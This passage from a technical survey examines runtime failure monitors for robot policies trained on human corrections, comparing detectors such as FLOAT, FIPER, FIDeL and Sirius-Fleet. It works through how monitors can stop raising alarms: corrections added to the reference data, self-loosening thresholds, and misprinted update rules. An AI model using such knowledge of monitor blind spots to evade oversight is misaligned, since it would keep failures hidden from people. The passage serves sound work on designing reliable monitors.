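The researchers also measured how far the 4B student's word choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached on its own. When the student trained only on the teacher's runs, the gap shrank to about 0.10 and then grew to 0.126. When it trained on mixed turns, the gap stayed near 0.10. The corrections worked as intended, but the student still failed almost three quarters of the tasks. It submitted a solution 97.9% of the time, so most of its failures looked like finished work. A monitor that checks only whether the agent gets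 stuck would miss nearly all of them.

Other groups choose different parts of the run to correct. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) switches from the student to the expert at a random turn and lets the expert continue, so the result can be checked with tests. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against labelling every turn because many actions can be judged right or wrong only later. It instead looks for the first error in the student's run, corrects from there, and filters out the teacher's own mistakes. A log of corrections made this way would be more useful to someone building a monitor, because it records where the trouble probably began.

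### How reliable the policy becomes in corrected states

A few corrections are enough to put a state into the training data, but they may not make the policy much more likely to succeed from that state. In the threading task of Mandlekar and colleagues, one round of HG-DAgger added about a third as many human-controlled steps as the original demonstrations contained, but the overall success rate went from 58.0% to 57.3%. The policy may have improved in the corrected states and got worse elsewhere, as one would expect from their argument about discarded steps.

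Step counts can also overstate coverage, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. *MoE-DAgger* collected 2,251 steps of correction for one task and 2,551 for another. At 20 steps per second, that is about two minutes of human control per task.

Success can differ sharply between stages of the same task. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, a robot had to put a pot on a stove, put a carrot in the pot and close the lid. After ten demonstrations and five previewed correction runs, the policy completed the whole task in 13 of 25 trials (52%) and finished 63 of 75 stages (84%). The 13 successes account for 39 of those stages, which leaves 24 for the 12 failures. A failed run can complete at most two stages, so each must have completed exactly two. The policy therefore got the carrot into the pot in every trial but failed to close the lid in 12 of them.

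The published results don't break down the corrections by stage, so there may have been fewer for the lid. But a monitor that treated everything in this policy's training set as safe would be wrong about the lid, even though it would be right about the carrot.

Even a policy that imitated human corrections perfectly would be unreliable in some corrected states, because people can't always rescue the robot either. In a small test for *RoboRecover*, a person took over from off-course states in 50 simulated scenarios and completed the task in 82% of them.

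## Leaving correction states out of the reference data

The most cautious approach is to train the policy on corrections but leave them out of the monitor's reference data. The monitor still compares every state with the original demonstrations, or with clean, unassisted successes, so a missed grasp raises an alarm in round five as it did in round one. This is close to the default in the field. Agia notes that researchers usually treat unreliable behaviour as an OOD detection problem, and the Sirius group's 2023 monitor also detects OOD states by comparing them with demonstrations only.

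The main argument for leaving correction states out of the reference data is that it keeps repeated mistakes from being treated as normal. Suppose a policy misses the cup in a third of its runs and people correct it each time. After a few rounds, the log holds dozens of missed grasps. If they all went into the reference data, a monitor that learns how common each kind of state is would gradually stop reacting to them. A monitor that looks for the closest match might stop reacting after a single example. The policy may also still need watching in these states. *FAR* (2026), a method for improving a robot's retries, starts from the observation that policies tend to repeat the same mistake after a failure.

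A fixed reference also makes it easier to compare rounds. If alarms fall from 30 runs in 100 to 10, the robot is probably straying from demonstrated behaviour less often. If someone had added corrections to the reference between rounds, the same fall could mean that the monitor had become more tolerant. Leaving corrections out also means that nobody has to decide where a recovery ends, or whether the operator steered well, before the monitor can run.

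### How FLOAT scores a run

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, describe a system in which several robots work at once and call for a person only when a detector raises an alarm. The detector, FLOAT, works like this:

1. Pass every frame of every expert demonstration through the policy's own image encoder and store the embeddings.
2. During a run, do the same with all the frames so far.
3. Match the run with each demonstration in turn and compute the cost of the match.
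4. Take the lowest of these costs as the run's score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores of successful runs, initially the 90th.

The matching uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one pile of material into the shape of another. Each of the demonstration's l frames holds 1/l of the material, and each of the run's t frames has room for 1/t. If μ_ij is the amount moved from demonstration frame i to run frame j, and c_ij measures how different their embeddings are, the cost of the match is

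min Σ_ij μ_ij c_ij

where every frame must give or receive exactly its share. Yu and colleagues define c as the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is high when frames are alike. They presumably mean a distance, such as one minus the similarity.

Because step 4 keeps only the lowest cost, a run needs to resemble just one demonstration to pass as normal. This helps when people do a task in several ways, but one bad run in the reference could also let every later run like it pass. A contaminated reference therefore does more harm to this kind of detector than to one that averages over all its data.

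While the robots work, the system shifts the percentile by 2.5 points after each missed failure or false alarm. It should lower the percentile after a miss, to make the detector more sensitive, and raise it after a false alarm. The published description reverses these directions, which looks like a slip, but implementing it as written would adjust the detector the wrong way.

### What ARMADA shows about a clean reference

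Yu and colleagues tested the system on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each policy started with 50 demonstrations and ran in three stages, with retraining after the first two. In each stage, they collected 30 runs and tested the failure detectors on those same runs.

Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. FLOAT's accuracy was nearly 95% across the four tasks, over 20% better than the two earlier detectors, LogpZO and STAC. LogpZO flagged most of the successful runs. STAC checks whether a policy's successive plans agree with each other, and letting it raise alarms alongside FLOAT made little difference.

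With ARMADA, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9% (presumably percentage points) over the three stages, more than four times the gain the group measured with Sirius. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3%, more than twice the fall with Sirius, although ARMADA needed more intervention in the first stage.

We can infer little about the reference data from these gains, because ARMADA also rewinds. After an alarm, the robot retraces its movements to the latest step at which the score was at most a fifth of its current value. The person puts the objects back as they were and then takes over. Yu and colleagues credit rewinding for the large gains on the mug and towel tasks, where a failed attempt can leave a mess that even a person struggles to fix. Rewinding probably also starts many corrections in states much like those in the demonstrations, so that leaving corrections out of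 the reference matters less. Yu and colleagues did not compare FLOAT with and without corrections in its reference.

It is unclear whether FLOAT's reference set stayed free of interventions. After each stage, Yu and colleagues merged the new runs, including the interventions, with the demonstrations to retrain the policy. They don't say whether they also added these runs to the set that FLOAT matches against. Their paper describes that set as the expert demonstrations that make up the training data, but from the first retraining on, the training data included more than the original 50 demonstrations. FLOAT's settings list a fixed 50 demonstrations, which suggests that the set did not grow. Their project page also mentions only "all expert demonstrations". *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) reuses the FLOAT score with expert demonstrations as its reference,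 but its policy learns from rewards.

Corrections can affect a detector with a clean reference in two other ways. One is through the encoder. FLOAT uses the policy's encoder, which changes when the policy retrains. Even if the 50 demonstrations stay the same, the new encoder may place a missed grasp closer to a good one than before, or farther away. An alarm would then not mean quite the same thing from one round to the next. A separate encoder that never changes would avoid this.

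The other is through the threshold. If a run lasts longer than the longest demonstration without an alarm, ARMADA records it as a success. A run in which the robot gets stuck without raising its score could therefore enter the set of "successful" runs that determines the threshold. A person would have to check the outcomes to keep such runs out.

### Learning from successes alone

FLOAT has to compare a run with every stored demonstration. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system that instead trains a network on the demonstrations. Of the several scores tested, LogpZO was the most consistent. Its network learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from zero than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

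The threshold varies over the course of the run, because some moments of a task are always stranger than others. FAIL-Detect splits a set of successful runs into two groups. The average score of one group at each time t gives a curve, μ_t. For each run in the other group, the program finds the largest amount by which the score ever departs from the curve. It then sets a margin h at the 95th percentile of those amounts, and the threshold at time t is

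μ_t + h·s(t)

where s(t) can make the margin wider at moments when scores vary more. A new successful run then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Retraining on corrections can break that condition. If the old policy rarely recovered from a miss and the new one often does, their successful runs no longer come from the same distribution.

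Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best score in each setting had an average accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, by the same measure that Yu and colleagues use. A score chosen in advance would probably be somewhat less accurate. Both figures are far above LogpZO's accuracy in the ARMADA experiments. Yu and colleagues suspect that LogpZO did poorly there because the starting positions varied widely, so results from one laboratory may not predict results in another.

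FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, requires high uncertainty in the policy's actions as well as a high novelty score. To measure the uncertainty, it has the policy propose many versions of its next few movements. For each future step, FIPER divides space into cells and computes the entropy

−Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of proposals that land in cell c. If eight proposals all land in one cell, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly among four cells, it is 2. FIPER adds these values over the planned steps and over a short window of time.

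In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes. It needed only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Requiring both signals for an alarm greatly reduced false alarms. When either signal was enough, FIPER caught every failure but raised no alarm on only 5% of successes.

Even with both signals, the monitor flagged about a third of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had chosen settings meant to flag between 1% and 10%. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the type of threshold used here. It also applies only to successes under familiar conditions, and most of the test runs had changed objects or starting positions. A stricter threshold that the guarantee does cover left 84% of successes unflagged but caught only 72% of failures.

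FIPER also shows how easily retries can slip into reference data that is supposed to exclude them. If an engineer collects a new set of successful runs after each round, the set will include any retries that ended well, even if nobody decided to count them as normal. To keep them out, the engineer has to either keep using the runs from the first round or discard successful runs that contain a recovery.

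### Retries that end well

The main objection to a clean reference is that correction training teaches the policy to do things the reference doesn't contain. In the earlier cup calculation, a monitor that flagged every recovery would have interrupted about 43% of the successful runs.

FLOAT's matching formula can penalize a successful run just for being slow. Suppose a demonstration has ten frames, with four of reaching, two of grasping and four of carrying. A successful run also has ten frames, but with six of reaching, two of grasping and two of carrying. Assume that frames from the same stage look identical and that frames from different stages are 0.5 apart. Every frame in the run has a perfect match in the demonstration. But the formula gives each frame a weight of 0.1 and must match all the frames in both sequences, so it has to pair two of the run's reaching frames with carrying frames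 in the demonstration. The penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0 for a run at the demonstrator's pace.

The robot in this example makes no mistake. If it instead spent one frame closing its gripper on air and another backing up, but otherwise followed the demonstration, the cost could be the same 0.1, because it would also lose two frames. FLOAT penalizes the lost time as well as the miss, so adding a few isolated frames of missed grasps to the reference would not solve the problem. The reference would need to include a whole run that was similarly slow, and it might already if someone hesitated in one of the 50 demonstrations.

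Xu and colleagues show how common false alarms can become. On the real robot, they set thresholds using successful runs from normal starting conditions, then changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel or using one of a new colour. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better. In simulation, where the change was a bumped camera, the original thresholds still worked well.

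Xu and colleagues partly defend the alarms, suggesting that successful runs should perhaps count as failures when they are slow or jerky, as they often were in unfamiliar conditions. That's reasonable if the robot folds the towel clumsily, but less convincing if it backs up smoothly and tries again, since the people who collected the corrections wanted it to do that.

In another of their tests, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. Xu and colleagues class this as a difficult but in-distribution case because the training data sometimes included that kind of recovery. Ordinary demonstrations can contain a few recoveries, as DROID's do, so someone who wants none in the reference data would have to find and remove them.

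FIPER's rule partly addresses the objection. A policy that has learned to back up after a miss may do so with little uncertainty. Its proposed movements would then agree with each other, so the rule would raise no alarm even though the view was unfamiliar. But it would also raise no alarm when a policy confidently repeats its mistake, which *FAR* describes as a common problem. Römer and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by changing objects and starting positions, so their results don't show how often either behavior occurs after training on corrections.

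### Filtering out harmless anomalies

Another reply is to keep the strict score and use a second model to determine whether each anomaly matters. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this with a monitor called FIDeL. For each moment of the demonstrations, FIDeL stores the average appearance of each patch of the camera image and how much that appearance varies. During a run, it uses optimal transport to match the current image's patches with those from every stored moment, and keeps the best match.

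FIDeL matches one image at a time, whereas FLOAT matches whole runs. Images of a robot waiting in a familiar position still match the reference data well, so slowness alone doesn't raise the score. FIDeL probably wouldn't flag the slow run in the ten-frame example. However, Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors that depend on what happened earlier, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong order. For the same reason, a robot that kept making the same failed approach might look normal much of the time.

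If enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL passes the case to a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text as input. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a heatmap of the suspicious areas. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or a failure, and only failures raise an alarm.

With this design, successful retries have fewer ways into the data than they do in the other detectors:

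| Detector | Source of normal states | Source of the threshold | How a successful retry could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | Expert demonstrations | The policy's successful runs | Through the threshold |
| FAIL-Detect | Demonstrations used to train the policy | The policy's successful runs | Through the threshold, or through both if the score is retrained on corrections |
| FIPER | The policy's successful runs | The same runs | Through both |
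| FIDeL | Half of the demonstrations | The other half | Only if a demonstrator retried |

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on *BotFails*, a dataset they collected for the purpose, and on soldering runs by a learned policy. They first measured how well its anomaly score ranks frames, with 50% equal to guessing. FIDeL scored 70.5% on *BotFails* and 86.7% on soldering, compared with 65.2% and 82.6% for LogpZO.

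The FIDeL evaluation then counted harmless anomalies as normal, since an ideal monitor would ignore them. Without the filter, the share of acceptable soldering frames that FIDeL did not flag dropped by 23%. With it, the complete system flagged 85.8% of failure frames and did not flag 74.8% of the others. The filter also discarded a few genuine failures.

These rates are for single frames, so they aren't comparable with the whole-run rates that FLOAT and FIPER report. If a quarter of acceptable frames still trigger an alarm, a robot that stopped at the first alarm would interrupt most of its successful runs, unless the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs. The filter is also slow to run. A policy that often retries would produce many anomalies, and Rolland and colleagues warn that too many would hold the system up.

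The bigger gap is that neither the paper nor the description of the *BotFails* dataset mentions recoveries as a category. *BotFails* has 178 expert demonstrations and 144 test runs across ten tasks, including making coffee and sorting screws. Its anomalies are either failures, such as handling mistakes, or harmless events, for which Rolland and colleagues give the examples of stray screws and a person walking past in the background. People controlled the robot throughout, so the dataset contains no retries that a policy had learned from corrections. A policy did control the robot in the soldering runs, but those include fewer types of anomaly.

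Good results on stray screws may not carry over to retries. One image is usually enough to show that a screw is out of the way. But a gripper that has closed on air may look the same after the third miss as after the first, even though the policy's chance of success in the cup calculation was much lower after the third. FIDeL's filter gets only the current image and one from a demonstration, so it can't count attempts. An engineer could add the number of attempts so far and the number of retries allowed to the model's text prompt, then test the filter on runs where some retries work and others don't.

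## Adding correction states to the reference data

A clean reference excludes correction states, even after the policy has trained on them. If those states are instead added to the reference after each round, the range of states the monitor counts as normal grows with the policy's training set.

The argument for adding correction states rests on the assumption that an agent needs an expert only in states that its training data represent poorly. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. Its system, RND-DAgger, uses the same kind of two-network novelty score as FIPER to decide when the expert should take over. After each round, it retrains the novelty network on all the expert's data so far, including corrections, which makes it less likely to call the expert again in the same state.

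Adding correction states to the reference data can reduce needless alarms. The earlier cup policy misses its first grasp half the time but eventually succeeds in about 87% of runs. Suppose each robot makes 20 runs an hour and each alarm takes a minute of someone's time. If every first miss raises an alarm, each robot causes 10 alarms an hour and one person can look after 6 robots. If alarms came only in the 13% of runs that fail, the same person could look after 23. No real monitor is that accurate, but fleet operators still have a reason to stop flagging recoveries that the policy has learned.

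*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) shows how well a growing reference can work for collecting labels. Its method, CRSAIL, lets the policy finish a run, then measures the distance from each visited state to the K-th nearest state the expert has already labelled. It asks the expert to label a state only if that distance exceeds a threshold, and it adds each newly labelled state to the reference. On a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder, CRSAIL matched the expert's reward with 28% of the labels DAgger used, and on a double pendulum it needed 3.4%.

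They set the threshold once, before training. Recalibrating it to the states the current policy was visiting largely stopped the number of questions from falling. This makes sense, since a threshold that always marks the most distant tenth of states as unfamiliar will do so however good the policy gets.

These results are better evidence about labelling than about safety. If CRSAIL wrongly skips a state, the policy misses one label, but if a live monitor fails to raise an alarm, the robot may break the cup. CRSAIL also did worse when its reference data contained failures. In a hopping task where the expert usually falls over after a few hops, CRSAIL needed 37% of DAgger's labels, while an older method, ThriftyDAgger, needed 28%. Firouzkouhi and colleagues explain that distance from the expert's states is less informative in this task.

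### How Sirius-Fleet checks for unfamiliar states

Liu (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, presented Sirius-Fleet, a successor to Sirius developed with six co-authors for robots that do many different tasks. It has a failure classifier as well as an OOD check. The OOD check uses a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from the robot's actions, and works like this:

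1. Turn each recorded observation into an embedding with the world model.
2. Shorten the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. For each task, run k-means on the embeddings from all rounds so far. This sorts them into k groups and gives each group a centre, the average of its members.
4. During a run, measure the distance from the current embedding to the nearest centre for that task.
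5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen percentile of the distances in the recorded data.

The third step uses data from every round, so corrections can change what counts as normal, and the change may be sudden. Suppose a group has 1,000 frames of good grasps, and 20 frames of a missed grasp lie 3 units from its centre. If k-means puts them in that group, the centre moves by only about 0.06 units and the miss still looks unusual. If a few more misses lead k-means to give them their own group, their distance to the nearest centre drops to nearly zero and the alarm stops.

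Sirius-Fleet also loosens the threshold as the robots need less help. The percentile is

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 exp(−3.2x)

where x is the share of the time that the robots run without human control. With no autonomous running, θ is 77.5. It reaches 91.6 when the robots run themselves half the time and 94.5 when they do so all the time. If new observations were spread out like the recorded ones, the share that the check flags would fall from 22.5% to 5.5%.

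The formula in the paper's text uses the intervention ratio as its variable, but the correct variable is almost certainly the autonomous share, which is on the axis of the paper's figure. A monitor built from the formula as printed would reverse the behaviour the paper describes, becoming stricter as the robots improved. With people in control 10% of the time, θ would be 82.3 instead of 94.2, and the check would flag about three times as many observations.

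Even with the right variable, the rule creates a feedback loop. Fewer alarms lead to fewer interventions, which increases the autonomous share and raises the threshold, so there are even fewer alarms. A monitor that misses failures could therefore raise its own threshold. The formula limits this effect because θ rises more slowly as the autonomous share grows. Going from half autonomous to fully autonomous adds less than three points to θ.

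Liu's group ran the system for three rounds on two sets of tasks, RoboCasa in simulation and Mutex on real robots. With people available to step in, the reported success rates were 94.8% and 95.8% in simulation and 92.5% and 96.3% on the real robots. The policy alone improved from 27.2% to 40.3% in simulation and from 25.0% to 71.5% on the real robots.

The system as a whole kept raising alarms as the reference data grew. In simulation, human help still added more than 54 percentage points to the success rate at the end, which required the monitor to keep alerting people to runs that were going wrong. However, the failure classifier may have raised many of those alarms, so the system's success doesn't show that its OOD check still detected familiar mistakes after three rounds. The system's success rate of more than 92% is also a poor measure of the policy alone, which failed most of its simulated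 tasks without help.

### How three corrections can silence an alarm

A simpler detector makes it easier to see how an alarm can disappear. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) calls an input OOD if its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference data is too far away. Suppose the monitor measures only the gripper's sideways offset from the cup handle when the gripper closes. In 50 demonstrations, that offset is spread evenly from −0.5 cm to 0.5 cm. The monitor uses k = 1 and raises an alarm if the nearest reference point is more than 0.5 cm away.

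In three runs, the policy closes the gripper 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2 cm from the handle and misses it. People correct all three, and an engineer adds those positions to the reference data. The retrained policy then misses again, at 3.1 cm. The nearest demonstration is 2.6 cm away, but the nearest correction is only 0.1 cm away, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Suppose the retrained policy recovers the grasp from there 30% of the time. Out of 100 such misses, the monitor would have raised 70 useful alarms and 30 needless ones with the old reference data. With the new data it raises none, so nobody is alerted to the 70 failures.

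The monitor raises the alarm again if it uses the distance to the tenth nearest reference point. Only three reference points lie near 3.1 cm, so the tenth nearest is a demonstration about 2.7 cm away. Ordinary grasps still pass, since even one at the edge of the demonstrated range has ten demonstrations within about 0.2 cm.

But this works only if each run counts once. A robot that records 20 frames per second and holds still for half a second after a miss produces ten nearly identical frames. If the engineer adds them all, one correction supplies all ten neighbours.

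| Reference data | Neighbours required | Miss at 3.1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | Alarm |
| Demonstrations and three corrections, one frame each | 1 | No alarm |
| Demonstrations and three corrections, one frame each | 10 frames | Alarm |
| Demonstrations and three corrections, ten frames each | 10 frames | No alarm |
| Demonstrations and three corrections, ten frames each | 10 runs | Alarm |

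To count by run, the monitor takes the closest frame from each recorded run and then finds the tenth closest of those. CRSAIL counts frames separately, and its results suggest that the number of neighbours, K, then makes little difference. On the pushing task, Firouzkouhi and colleagues tried K from 1 to 9 and found that the number of questions barely changed. They suggest that isolated points are rare in data recorded in sequence. They recalibrated the threshold for each K, so the test is not quite the same as keeping a fixed radius. But the likely reason for the result is that a state's nearest neighbours often come from the same few seconds of the same run, which applies to a fixed radius too.

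Counting by run only postpones the problem, though. If the policy misses at this position in one run out of ten and each round has 30 runs, people will have corrected it there more than ten times by the end of round four. Ten corrections are enough to stop the alarm, whether or not the policy has learned to recover, so the alarm stops soonest for the mistakes the policy makes most often.

It would be safer to count runs in which the policy recovered without help, since those are evidence that it can. Even so, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. A person who takes over at every alarm prevents the policy from attempting a recovery, so the engineer would need to collect those attempts in simulation, or somewhere that a failure does no harm.

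### Which steps to add

An engineer who decides to expand the reference still has to choose which parts of each intervention to include. In the cup run from earlier, where the person takes over at step 140, the choices have quite different effects:

| What the engineer adds | Steps | What may stop raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the recovery | 169 | Very little, since demonstrations already visit such states |
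| The correction segment | 170–219 | Unusual ways of completing the grasp |
| The recovery and correction segments | 140–219 | Also backing up, and the missed grasp where it starts |
| The pre-intervention segment as well | 120–219 | Also the bad approach that led to the miss |

Adding only the end of the recovery is the most cautious option, but it doesn't help much with false alarms because the monitor would still flag the policy whenever it backed up. This option might help where people bring the arm back to the edge of the familiar region and the original demonstrations are sparse.

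Correction segments are more useful. The operator may approach the cup from an unusual side or take longer over the grasp, and a policy that learns to do the same should not need help every time. These states are also less likely to resemble a failure, provided the recovery ended before the correction began. If the operator skipped the recovery and pushed the gripper straight toward the handle, the correction segment starts at the missed grasp and adds it to the reference data.

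Recovery segments have this problem even when the operator does everything right, because a recovery starts from the state that needed correcting. At step 140 the person has control, but the camera still shows a gripper closed beside the handle. To a monitor that uses only images, the first frame of the recovery is practically the same as the last frame of the mistake, so using only human-controlled steps still adds images of the policy's mistakes to the reference data. Leaving out the first second or so of each recovery would reduce the overlap, but it would also cause more alarms when the policy begins to back up.

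Adding the pre-intervention segment is the hardest choice to defend because it trains the monitor to classify the approach that leads to the miss as normal. A warning would be most useful during that approach, while there is still time to prevent the miss.

These steps can still be worth keeping for training. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), after two rounds, policies trained on complete corrected runs averaged 79.77% progress on folding a box and hanging a jacket, compared with 69.77% for policies trained only on the interventions. But using the same files as the monitor's reference would add the mistakes along with the corrections. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the steps that lead to a failure as expert supervision even in training, although a policy can still learn from such mixed data if training accounts for the value of different steps. A nearest-neighbour monitor doesn't distinguish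 between steps in this way, because it treats every point in its reference as normal.

### When added states don't count

Adding corrections to the reference data does not guarantee that the monitor will treat them as normal. In the rice-scooping system of Ingelhag and colleagues, for example, the training sets include both the takeovers and the buffered moments before them.

Ingelhag and colleagues turn each observation into 1,056 numbers, made up of two image embeddings of 512 numbers and two embeddings of the robot's pose with 16 each. They do this for a policy's whole training set, using that policy's own encoder, and estimate the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new observation x is then

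d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the training data followed a bell-shaped distribution, an ordinary observation would have a distance of about √1056, or 32. The two strongest policies started one trial at around 40, close to that value. The weakest policy peaked at about 160, five times the ordinary value.

To estimate μ and Σ, they used scikit-learn's *MinCovDet*, a routine designed to resist outliers. By default, it starts with a little over half of the data, selected so that the points lie close together, then discards outliers before making its final estimate. According to its documentation, it should not be used on data that form several clusters.

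Takeovers could easily form such a cluster. The 60 plain demonstrations of rice scooping last 869 seconds, or about 14.5 seconds each. The best policy's training set, with 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers, lasts 466 seconds. If its demonstrations are of average length, they take up about 290 seconds, and the takeovers make up the other 176 seconds, or 38% of the data. A routine that starts from just over half of the data could leave out most of the takeovers. The monitor would then give high distances to states the policy had trained on, even though the engineer had included them in the reference data.

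Ingelhag and colleagues report distances for test runs but not for the takeovers, so it is unclear whether adding takeovers to the reference data made the model treat them as normal. An engineer can check by scoring the takeover frames after fitting the model. If the frames score as unusual, the expanded reference works more like one without takeovers.

There is also little evidence about how well this distance would work as an alarm. The group set no threshold, so they do not report how often it would miss failures or raise false alarms. The distance peaked near the end of a trial for both strong policies, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. It stayed nearly constant whenever the view did not change. It might therefore react to a harmless jolt but miss a robot that had stalled in a familiar position.

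### Comparing actions as well as images

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a more recent system tested on a two-armed robot, addresses part of the missed-grasp problem. Each entry in its monitor's reference data pairs the camera images from one moment with the next 40 recorded actions. The monitor rebuilds this data after every round from the policy's whole training set, which grows to include the human-controlled segments of successful runs. The set excludes the steps before a takeover and corrections from runs that still failed.

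At each check, the monitor finds the 16 entries whose images best match the current view. It then selects the three of these whose actions are closest to the policy's plan. It rejects the plan if the images match poorly or the actions differ too much, and it hands control to a person after two rejections in a row.

In the cup example, the entry from step 140 would pair an empty gripper with backing up. If the new policy misses the cup and then plans to lift the arm as though it were holding it, the plan doesn't match the entry, and the monitor can raise an alarm. If the policy plans to back up, the plan matches and the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that compares only images can't tell these two cases apart.

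A match still means only that the policy is attempting something a person once did. If the second grasp fails half the time, the monitor will accept the start of failed recoveries as readily as the start of successful ones. The three selected entries can also come from the same run, so three neighbouring moments from a single correction could be enough to support a plan.

Tang and Zhi partly address repeated failures. While the policy is in control, the monitor searches only a short window in each of 16 recorded runs, and these windows can only move forward. In one test, the researchers lowered an object while keeping its appearance similar, so that the robot's normal grasp failed. As the robot kept trying, the windows moved forward until they reached the ends of the recordings, and the monitor then called for help. It did so in all ten runs, compared with three out of ten when the windows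 did not update. The monitor did not need to recognise the failed grasp, because it could detect that the robot was still working after the recordings had run out.

Across seven real tasks, the policy's average success rate rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds with the automatic system. It reached 68.6% when people decided when to take over and hand back control. The automatic system also needed less human control, averaging 123 seconds per task instead of 180. With 25 trials per task, results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the automatic system did better on five of the seven.

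Tang and Zhi tested the monitor directly in a smaller experiment on a box-packing task. They moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. The monitor called for help at the right time in all ten runs with the moved box and never interrupted the normal runs. RND-DAgger's novelty score, adapted to the same robot, interrupted nine of the ten normal runs. The results are impressive, but they cover only one version of the policy on one stage of one task. Tang and Zhi also tried removing the image comparison, the action comparison and the window updates, but they didn't try removing the corrections from the reference data, so we don't know whether adding them made the monitor better or worse.

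Their thresholds come from six expert demonstrations that are kept out of both the reference and the training set. After each round, the monitor rescores these six runs with the new policy and the rebuilt reference. This avoids the difficulty Firouzkouhi and colleagues found with recalibration, because the calibration runs stay the same as the policy's behaviour changes. Alarms can still become rarer as the policy improves.

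### Adjusting the threshold instead

It is also possible to reduce needless alarms without adding any corrections to the reference. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, fit their monitor to successful original demonstrations and use each intervention only to adjust the threshold. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the system concludes that it asked for help too late and lowers the threshold. If there is no reversal and the policy would have done much the same as the expert, it concludes that it asked too early and raises the threshold. Otherwise the threshold stays put. The update is

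γ_new = γ exp(−βy)

where γ is the threshold, β sets the size of the adjustment, and y is 1 for "too late", −1 for "too early" and 0 for neither.

Adjusting the threshold keeps repeated mistakes out of the reference. It also takes into account whether the policy now agrees with the expert, which growing the reference does not. On two simulated tasks, adjusting the threshold led to better policies after retraining than keeping it fixed. The expert was a program, so its reactions were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

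The drawback is that one threshold covers every state in the task. With β = 0.1, three needless alarms in a row raise the threshold by 35%. If all three came from harmless recoveries at the cup, the monitor also becomes less sensitive at the shelf, where nobody has corrected the policy. Adding a correction state to the reference data has a more local effect, at least in a nearest-neighbour monitor with a fixed threshold.

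Hu and colleagues tell their operators to back up before doing anything else, so nearly every takeover would begin with a reversal. Zhao and colleagues' method uses reversals as a sign that help came too late, so it would keep lowering the threshold even when the alarm had come at a reasonable time. An engineer who wanted to combine the two would have to find another sign of late help.

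## Training a classifier on where people stepped in

A monitor that compares states with reference data can only label a corrected state as close enough to the data or not. A classifier can learn states under human control as a separate class, neither normal nor anomalous, and treat the steps just before each takeover as the warning sign. This also suits robots when failures must be avoided. People usually step in before something breaks, so an intervention log contains many near-failures and few complete failures.

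### How the 2023 Sirius monitor works

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, added a classifier of this kind to Sirius. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. An encoder turns the camera images and the robot's own position readings into an embedding.
2. The policy chooses an action from the embedding, and a dynamics model predicts the next embedding. Repeating this gives an imagined run 10 steps long. The dynamics model is partly random, so the monitor can imagine 200 different futures.
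3. An OOD check measures how far these futures lie from the nearest embedding in the expert demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, the monitor asks for help.
4. Otherwise, a classifier sorts each future into failure, normal running or intervention. The current step counts as failing if the failure result, averaged over the futures, exceeds 0.6.
5. The monitor calls a person if 5 of the last 10 steps count as failing.

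The policy and the dynamics model use the same embeddings, so the monitor can run the policy forward without generating any images. Looking ahead can also trigger the alarm much earlier. In the cup run, the policy starts to go wrong at step 120 and the person takes over at step 140. If the monitor's predictions were perfect, it would first detect the problem at step 110 and alert someone at step 114.

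The classifier is trained after the encoder, policy and dynamics model, using labels from the intervention log. Pre-intervention steps count as failures, steps under human control as interventions, and the policy's other steps as normal. Training uses equal numbers of steps from each class, although normal steps are far more common in the log.

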